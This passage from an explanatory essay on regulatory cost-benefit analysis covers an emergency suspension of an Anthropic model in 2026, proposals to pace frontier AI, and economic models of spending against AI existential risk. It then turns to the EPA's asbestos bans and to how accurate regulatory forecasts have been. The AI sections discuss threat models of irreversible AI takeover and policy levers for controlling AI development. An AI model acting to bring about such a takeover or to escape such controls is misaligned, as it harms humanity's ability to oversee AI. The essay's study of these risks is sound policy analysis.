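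Another invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a reported weakness is serious, and that a serious weakness creates a 10 per cent chance of a $50 billion attack in each week of exposure. The expected harm is $250 million a week. A suspension that costs $500 million over 19 days costs about $184 million a week, so the government should suspend the model first and investigate afterwards. If a week of tests then lowers the chance of a serious weakness to 0.5 per cent, the expected harm falls to $25 million a week and the government should restore the model. A rule requiring a full analysis before any action would have blocked a sensible suspension.

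The argument justifies a withdrawal only for as long as the checks take, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and ended because he chose to end it. Officials in his position, like a licensing agency, have more to fear from an attack than from a needless delay. Some of the damage is also permanent, since a small company that fails during the withdrawal will not reopen when the model returns. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make its safeguards perfect, so the same standard would halt nearly every new release. Amazon's researchers did something useful when they found the weakness, but other companies may hesitate to report one if they could suddenly lose a product they sell or depend on.

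A time limit would meet most of these objections. Officials could act at once on a written statement of the danger, but the order would lapse after a week or so unless they showed that a longer suspension was worth its cost and that no narrower measure would be enough. Their evidence would still be poor, but they would have more of it than on the first evening. In June, a time limit would at least have made the department explain itself before the third week.

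### Published weights

The government could switch off Fable 5 because its weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer does not stop other people from running their copies.

What a government must know before a model's release depends on whether the developer can withdraw it afterwards. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $1 billion in a year and has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that causes $10 billion of damage a month. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected damage is $100 million, and the release is clearly worthwhile. If nobody can withdraw it and the damage continues all year, the expected damage is $1.2 billion, and the release does more harm than good. A government can therefore rely on emergency orders for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but if the developer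 plans to publish the weights, any order to stop the model has to come before release.

The difference is one of degree, because a foreign laboratory that has already collected a hosted model's answers for distillation can keep using them after a shutdown, and a thief can steal unpublished weights. The permanence of published weights also has benefits. If Legion had run its software on a model with published weights, the order of 12 June could not have interrupted its business, and a government could not have punished the developer by cutting off the developer's customers.

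## Slowing frontier AI: weighing delay against catastrophe

The June 2026 order stopped two models from one company for less than three weeks. Some researchers want the US government to slow every leading AI developer for about a year, because they fear that AI that automates AI research will improve faster than anyone can make it safe. A law that did this would also delay any benefits of the technology, including new medicines.

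### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. It wrote the proposals about a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on tools for slowing AI. The group wants to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

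| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Companies use all their computation to serve customers and none to improve models | It leaves no computation for safety research |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computation serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Research that improves safety often improves capability too |
| Lag | Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
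| Risk ceiling | Each company keeps existential risk below 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will press assessors to lower them |

The group would begin with a pause if danger seemed close, then move to either the floors or the lag, and adopt the ceiling once competent outside assessors existed. Under the floors, companies would have to publish their safety research, so a company that used the 25 per cent to make its models more capable would pay for work that its competitors could also use. The group likes the ceiling best because it rewards safety instead of slowness. A company could meet it by choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much computation.

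Its forecasters' median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030. They agree that strict pacing should start by then, but disagree about whether it should start now.

In the group's worked example, AI developed at full speed would surpass top human experts at nearly everything in another 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. A risk ceiling would lower that chance to about 40 per cent. China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could delay for about a year before losing its lead. All these numbers are judgements, and the group does not estimate how much output a delay would sacrifice.

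### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of income people should give up to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3 per cent of them. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

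In his model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of living on afterwards, and β discounts the future. At the best *x*, one more dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption:

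u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives the spending rule:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (βV ÷ (u′(c) × c))

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At a value of $10 million per statistical life and consumption of $56,000 a year, it is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess for η and 1 per cent for the risk, which gives

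0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income on safety, even if they care nothing for future generations.

His fuller model lets η change with spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in about a third of the runs. It falls to zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, for example if the baseline risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending is five times less effective.

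The 15.8 per cent figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending that share for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones says that removing the whole 1 per cent risk would be worth $100,000. The error seems to be one of units, because the formula counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost.

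If the formula includes the cost of all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. It rises to 8.3 per cent of GDP at a risk of 5 per cent and 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is too high as well. The rough calculation is also affected, since it justifies spending 1.8 per cent of a single year's income, or 0.18 per cent a year for a decade. Jones's case for heavy spending therefore requires a risk several times larger than the one he assumes. A risk that large is not far-fetched, because the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

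### From spending to delay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

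Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this sum at 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to people in other countries, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, benefits exceed costs more than twentyfold.

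The argument is weakest at the 0.1-point figure, which they defend mainly by calling it a low bar. But the package would still break even at 0.06 points.

This argument supports spending on vaccines, pathogen monitoring and safety research, but it does not carry over to slowing technology. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation among the burdens that voters would reject, since people might miss out on consumer goods and cures. Their method can still be used to estimate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that delaying AI by a year leaves American output 1 per cent lower in every later year. With GDP at about $30 trillion, that is a loss of $300 billion a year, or about $4.3 trillion in present value at a 7 per cent discount rate. On their cautious figures, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI is so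 productive that the delay leaves output 10 per cent lower, the risk has to fall by about 6.6 points.

### What people would lose by waiting

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. Jones recounts the surprising finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

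A simplified calculation shows why longer life matters so much. If someone has 40 years left, each worth 4.5 years of present consumption, their remaining life is worth 180 years of that consumption. If extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, as in Jones's 2025 model, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year only from 4.5 to 5.5.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Value of remaining life | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
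| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 180 | 0% |
| Ten times the consumption | 216 | 17% |
| Twice the remaining years | 360 | 50% |
| Both | 432 | 58% |

A person can only enjoy so much consumption in a year, but a second forty years is worth as much as the first. Anyone who expects AI to cure ageing will therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects it to make goods cheaper. (These are the largest risks worth taking if the only alternative is never to have the technology. They do not show that anyone should take such a risk now when it might be smaller next year.)

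Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines how the timing of superintelligence affects the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die fairly soon without a great advance in medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

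About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If the risk of catastrophe is now 20 per cent, launching at once saves 80 per cent of today's people on average. If the launch is delayed by a year, 99.25 per cent of them are still alive to benefit, so the delay saves more people on average if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

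That is a low bar for a year of good safety research, but a long pause would eventually fail to clear it, because just as many people would die in each further year while the remaining risk would get harder to reduce. The deaths are therefore a strong reason to oppose an indefinite ban, but only a weak one to oppose the delay of a year or so that the AI Futures Project has in mind. The average also hides a conflict between generations. For an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

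Someone who treats rights as constraints will also ask whether a pause *harms* the people who die waiting. A company that gives up a line of medical research wrongs no patient, but a government that forbids the research stops people who were willing to help, which is worse than doing nothing. Still, patients have no claim to a drug that nobody has invented, or at least none as strong as their claim not to be poisoned. Their deaths should count fully in the calculation, but it is hard to see them as a rights violation that only an overwhelming benefit could excuse.

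### Gan's model of a safe delay

Whether delay lowers the risk at all depends on what people do with the time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computation between customers, research on capability and research on safety. The chance of catastrophe in each month depends on the hazard

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

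*h* is the danger of running a model as capable as the present one, which accumulates over time. *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. If the hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down adds months of running dangerous models and leaves the number of steps unchanged, but it also gives more time to build up *S*, so delay is worthwhile only if safety research works.

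Gan's scenario, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, has 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator promises to keep the hazard below roughly 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. With all computation devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. Development and the permitted delay add up to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the safety work alone would take longer than that, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

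Gan's solution is for the company to use all its computation for safety research for a year, and only then develop. Its computation quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computation instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research or for customers.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research, compared with the scenario | Risk of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over two years | Lost over five years |
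| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare computation for safety | 69% | 8% | All | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | All | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computation with customers | 100% | 8% | About half | 4.1% |

The five-year losses are small because AI services grow so fast in the scenario that most of their value comes after development has finished.

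Gan does not convert risk and lost services into a common unit, so the model alone does not show whether the plan passes a cost-benefit test, but a break-even calculation can. The plan in the second row gives up 13 per cent of five years of AI services and lowers the risk by 67 points, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least a fifth as bad as losing all five years of services. Nearly everyone would agree that it would be, but the 75 per cent starting risk is disputable. Gan notes that a lower starting risk scales down the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so the same plan can be compared at other starting risks.

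| Risk at full speed | Risk under the plan | How many times worse than losing five years of AI services a catastrophe must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 8% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 140 |

By Jones's figures, extinction is as bad for each person as losing 180 years of consumption. If five years of AI services are worth one year of consumption, extinction is 180 times as bad as losing those services, and the plan passes the cost-benefit test even in the last row. It fails in that row if the services are worth two years of consumption, because extinction is then only 90 times as bad.

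The plan's true cost is probably higher than 13 per cent. Under the stricter version, customers receive nothing for two and a half years, yet Gan assumes the company's computation keeps doubling every six months. A company with no customers would struggle to pay for the chips. If computation grew more slowly, repeating the company's development path would take a larger share of it, leaving less for safety.

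### When slowing down raises the risk

In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. A lag long enough to use up the year would raise it by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

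Timing matters for the same reason. A pause that starts early holds development at a fairly harmless model while researchers learn. By month 16, starting a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains to be protected. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, in which companies use all their computation for customers, reaches that point about a month earlier. Anyone who waits for clear evidence of danger before pausing may therefore wait too long.

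A monthly ceiling also guarantees less than it appears to. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 per cent a month for 30 months, the total risk would reach 59 per cent. Companies would usually stay well below the ceiling in the early months, but a legislature that wanted to limit the total risk should write that limit into the law.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), considers a rival, such as China, that starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its early progress by picking up the leader's advances. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the rival keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a lag lowers the danger from the leader's own models but raises the danger to the world, because the delay comes late and the rival catches up when both have very capable models. An agreement to pause together would avoid this, but secret cheating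 takes less and less time as computation grows. In Gan's example, each country has enough reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would leave China less to copy, and that American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. Both points are plausible for a year, but neither advantage would help once China had caught up.

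### Waiting in order to learn

So far, delay has been useful because researchers use it to make AI safer. Delay can also be useful if it only lets people find out how dangerous AI is. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 20 per cent chance of being bad, with a value of −300. If it is good, waiting a year reduces its value by 10.

| Circumstances | Value of launching now | Value of waiting a year |
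| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm is permanent, and a year reveals whether the technology is bad | 20 | 72 |
| The harm is permanent, and a year reveals nothing | 20 | 12 |
| A year reveals the truth, and withdrawing a bad technology limits the harm to 30 | 74 | 72 |

In the first row, launching would pass a cost-benefit test that compared it with never launching, although waiting is worth 52 more. Economists call this difference option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. It disappears if people learn nothing by waiting, or if they can undo their mistakes.

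In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the first kind of case, in which society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes. They find that gradual adoption is best if the harm would be irreversible. They also find that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. This reverses the usual argument that a promising technology should be regulated lightly. In Joshua Gans's model, people discover harms by using a technology, so there is much less reason to wait.

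In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator but is too willing to take risks, since it keeps much of the gain and bears only part of the harm. The best rule is a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company may go slower, and if it does, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, and its caution helps everyone. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon.

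The result favours an adjustable cap over a fixed pause, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high or low to set the cap. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because further scaling did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. The model also does not specify who would measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap.

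Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw a milder conclusion from the value of keeping options open. They would avoid overregulating now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Training auditors and testing ways to check how companies use computation would cost little, and the AI Futures Project recommends much the same preparation. But if governments only prepare, the need may become clear too late for a pause to help, as in Gan's scenario.

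### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss and assume that the result is finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that it need not be. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poor. Under Jones's assumption about consumption, it is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose the disasters that cause these falls have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and that the pattern continues without end. Each possible disaster then adds the same amount to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, since 100 × 1/100 and 10,000 × 1/10,000 are both 1, and the total over infinitely many disasters has no limit.

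Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It applies when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse, as it tends to do when people have little evidence about them. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today for a little more security, though Weitzman did not recommend that. An analyst can avoid the result by capping how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends mostly on the cap, which can't be determined from data. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, including that the value of an extra dollar grows without bound as consumption approaches zero.

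Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, limit their counts to the deaths of people alive today or soon to be born. Jones shows that his baseline spending nearly doubles, to 29.5 per cent of GDP, if people also care about one future generation of the present size. On his figures, if they cared equally about a thousand such generations, it would be worth giving up a third of a year's consumption to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley say that this kind of argument goes too far, because no democratic government could impose such sacrifices. That is a good reason for a government not to rely on the argument, but it does not show that future people matter less.

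The theorem also supports slowing AI less than it first seems to, because the losses from delay can have an extreme tail too. AI might let people live for thousands of years, or prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. A pause might give a dictatorship a permanent advantage. If the possible losses are unlimited on both sides, the expected values cannot be compared, and a cost-benefit test cannot show which choice is better. An analyst who limits the losses on one side must also limit them on the other.

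### The dispute over speculative risk

The legal scholar John McGinnis would reject most of this modelling at the first step. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that AI's existential risks are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which research is dangerous. He also argues that national rules would help rogue states and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would instead subsidise the development of AI that does not threaten humanity, which he thinks would also teach people about the dangers.

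Some of this argument is weaker now. The danger is harder to call remote when forecasters expect fully automated software engineering within a few years. The 2026 proposals also avoid one of his objections, because a pause or a compute floor does not require officials to pick out the dangerous research. It slows dangerous and harmless research alike, which is why it costs so much. His point about verification remains serious, as Gan's 19 months show.

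Computer scientists made a similar argument in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, saying that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. Matthew Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) replies that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. When a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

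Maximin is hard to apply when delay could also end badly. If the worst outcome of racing is a takeover by American AI, and the worst outcome of pausing is a takeover by less carefully built Chinese AI, the rule gives no clear reason to pause. Steel's consistency condition raises the same difficulty for precaution. Tokson's word "nontrivial" also reintroduces probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

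Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act, based on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. One of their precedents is a judgment against Romania for failing to assess the dangers of an industrial site seriously or tell the public about them. That judgment supports a duty to investigate AI and publish the findings much better than a duty to slow it down. The Rio Declaration, which they also cite, refers only to "cost-effective measures". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms but will need safety measures as AI approaches human abilities.

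The next table shows how much the probability matters. It starts with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a ceiling would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, applies the same proportional cut in hazard to smaller risks, and compares the result with the break-even points of 0.7 and 6.6.

| Risk at full speed | Fall in risk from a year's delay | If the delay leaves output 1% lower | If it leaves output 10% lower |
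| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 35 points | Passes | Passes |
| 10% | 6.2 points | Passes | Narrowly fails |
| 5% | 3.1 points | Passes | Fails |
| 0.1% | 0.06 points | Fails | Fails |

Someone who accepts the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers could support or oppose the delay, depending on how productive they expect AI to be. Someone who agrees with McGinnis that catastrophe is improbable should oppose it. If safety research does not work, the delay leaves the risk unchanged or raises it, and so fails the cost-benefit test in every row.

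McGinnis's subsidies are much easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance over the decade. On their cautious figures, the benefits would match that cost if the research lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Even if the total risk were 0.1 per cent, the research would need to remove only about 1/65 of it. The research would also help show how productive safety work is, which a government needs to know to judge whether a year's delay would make anyone safer.

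## The asbestos ban: can regulators run a cost-benefit test reliably?

The debate about slowing AI relies on figures that nobody can check against experience. Asbestos should have been an easier case for a cost-benefit test, because companies had used it for decades and doctors had studied its victims. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later, a federal court threw out most of the ban, mainly because the EPA had not shown that milder rules would fail.

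### The ban and its cost per life

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and most solvents. Breathing its dust can scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA act against any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", using "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately.

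EPA planned to phase out most asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, and cost $450 to $800 million. That is $2.2 to $5.4 million per life saved. Adjusted for inflation, this is close to the value officials put on a statistical life today.

The products behind this average differed widely. Brakes and other friction products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost. The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which struck down the ban, quotes EPA's figures for some of the others.

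| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.3 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The ban as a whole might have passed a cost-benefit test, but the parts covering pipe and shingles would have failed. An analyst who looked only at the total would have missed this, because the net benefits of banning asbestos in brakes offset the net costs elsewhere in the ban.

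### What the judges objected to

The Act listed seven kinds of restriction, from a total ban to milder measures such as warning labels. The Fifth Circuit held that EPA had to start with the least burdensome option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder one would not protect people adequately. EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation. It considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates.

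The judges said that Congress had not demanded a full cost-benefit analysis. They did read "unreasonable risk" as requiring EPA to balance costs against benefits, and they did not believe that Congress would have thought it reasonable to spend $200 to $300 million to save about seven lives. (In a footnote they observed that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people than that over the same thirteen years.)

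They also found faults in the calculations. EPA discounted each life from the date of exposure, although asbestos diseases usually appear decades later. If a disease appears 30 years after exposure, discounting from the date it appears, at EPA's rate of 3 per cent, makes each life saved count as 0.41 of a life. EPA had also estimated some exposures by analogy with similar work, and did not disclose this until after the hearings. Without those estimates, the number of lives saved by the gasket ban falls from 32 to 6.7, which raises the cost per life to between $31 million and $39 million.

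The judges also objected that EPA had counted only the lives saved by 2000 and treated later ones as "unquantified benefits" that could justify the price of the pipe ban. They accepted that such benefits may tip the balance in a close case, but said an agency cannot leave out benefits it could have estimated and then rely on them to justify any cost. This seems fair, because a longer period would have added costs as well as lives saved, and nobody could tell whether it would have made the pipe ban look better.

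The most serious objection concerned the safety of substitutes. EPA conceded that making plastic pipe might cause as much cancer as making asbestos pipe, yet refused to estimate the harm. It also had evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might be less safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes. An engineer who had worked on EPA's study warned that extra road deaths would outweigh the lives saved. EPA expected the ban on friction products to save about 102 lives over thirteen years, or roughly eight a year. About 45,000 people a year were then dying on American roads, so a rise of 0.02 per cent would have cancelled the benefit. EPA should have examined the danger, but no study could have measured such a small effect in advance.

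The court sent the rule back to EPA but left in place the bans on products that nobody was making when EPA issued it, and accepted that EPA could ban future uses. According to Rothschild (2024), the Act was long considered a dead letter after the decision, and EPA stopped trying to use this power to ban chemicals. The duty to examine every milder option explains much of this. For twelve products and seven kinds of restriction, EPA might have to make 84 comparisons, and a mistake in any of them might give a manufacturer grounds to sue.

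### The 2016 amendment and the second ban

Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016. EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable, without considering costs, and if it is, must restrict the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA still has to consider costs, as far as practicable, when choosing between restrictions. This resembles the floor in nuclear licensing, where cost can affect how a plant reaches the required level of safety but not the level itself.

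EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported. By then, the country's use of raw asbestos had fallen to less than a thousandth of its peak in the early 1970s. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) covers some brakes and gaskets, as well as eight plants that use asbestos to make chlorine and caustic soda. Converting the plants would cost about $3 billion, but EPA expected their owners to do this eventually without a rule. It therefore counted only the cost of converting them sooner, minus the energy savings. The table adds the small cost of replacing imported brakes.

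| Discount rate | Better caustic soda keeps its higher price? | Yearly cost | Yearly value of cancers prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | Yes | Saves $0.7 million | $6,000 |
| 3% | No | $7.3 million | $6,000 |
| 7% | Yes | $34.2 million | $3,000 |
| 7% | No | $43.2 million | $3,000 |

A regulator who counted only these figures would approve the rule in the first row and reject it in the others. Counting the cancers does not change the result, which depends on the discount rate and the price of caustic soda. EPA thought that cleaner air from lower electricity use might be worth millions of dollars a year, enough to reverse the result in the second row but perhaps not in the last two. It had no cost figures for most of the gaskets, and it left out asbestosis and some routes of exposure.

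The benefit is small mainly because few people are still exposed. But a worker who handles asbestos may face a high risk, and someone who agrees with Keating that a rule must be justifiable to each person will care more about that worker's risk than about the total benefit. The amended Act lets EPA regulate because of that risk, and a cost-benefit veto could have stopped it.

The second ban has survived so far. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. Chemical manufacturers' associations then argued in court that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured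 it or its members. The court did not decide whether the rule was lawful. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, under the same Act. A challenger to the asbestos rule with better evidence of injury might therefore have won.

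### How accurate forecasts have been

A single badly prepared rule is weak evidence about cost-benefit analysis in general. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared official forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. They called a forecast accurate if the actual figure came within 25 per cent of it. Regulators overestimated the total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

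Overestimating the total cost of rules does not necessarily bias cost-benefit tests against protection. Harrington and his colleagues found that EPA and OSHA had overestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they had underestimated it. The agencies' estimates of total costs were too high largely because the rules had changed less than officials expected, as some firms did not comply and others had already cleaned up. If officials expect 100 factories to spend $1 million each and only 60 do, the cost is 40 per cent lower than forecast, but the benefit is probably lower by about as much, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

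Unexpected inventions also made cost estimates too high, especially where a rule used taxes or tradable permits and let companies find the cheapest method. The cotton dust standard fits this pattern, since mills met it partly by buying faster machines and spent less than a third of the predicted capital cost.

Two later comparisons covered benefits as well as costs. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and found that agencies had forecast the ratio of benefits to costs accurately for 11, overestimated it for 22 and underestimated it for 14. Harrington re-examined the question a year later with 61 rules and found no clear bias in either direction. Most later work consists of case studies of a few rules at a time. None of these collections is a random sample, because they include only rules whose effects someone thought worth measuring.

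Financial rules seem even harder to assess. In 2015 the legal scholar John Coates published case studies of six, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirements for companies' internal controls, higher capital requirements for banks, and the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. He concluded that nobody could yet produce a precise and reliable cost-benefit analysis of such rules, and that the numbers would be "guesstimates". A capital requirement, for example, is worth having if it prevents a financial crisis, so the analyst needs a model of the whole economy that can predict crises. Costs can also be hard to predict. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected the internal control rule to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees, but large companies later reported total costs in the millions.

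Coates objected only to presenting guesses as measurements, not to thinking through costs and benefits. How much an error matters depends on how far apart the costs and benefits are. Suppose about two in three forecasts of the ratio of benefits to costs are within a certain factor of the true ratio, and overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. The table gives the chance that a rule which appears to pass a cost-benefit test actually costs more than it saves.

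| Forecast ratio of benefits to costs | Chance of a wrong answer if forecasts are usually within a factor of 2 | Chance if they are usually within a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 40% | 47% |
| 2 | 16% | 38% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% |
| 100 | Almost none | 2% |

The same figures apply to rules that appear to fail by the same margin. A test could be reliable for a familiar workplace hazard, except in close cases. For a new technology, where a tenfold error would be unsurprising, a rule that seems to cost twice what it saves has a 38 per cent chance of being worthwhile.

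### When the official numbers change

The result of a cost-benefit analysis can also change after an election, even if the analyst makes no mistake. The American government has changed both the discount rate and its assumptions about the damage from greenhouse gases. In 2023 EPA adopted a central estimate of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, when the interim federal figure was $51. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that maintained the federal figures, and in May the White House told agencies not to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute required it. In January 2026 EPA also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines.

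Suppose a rule costs $100 million and prevents a million tonnes of emissions. It has a net benefit of $90 million at the 2023 price, a net cost of $49 million at the interim price, and a net cost of $100 million if the emissions have no price.

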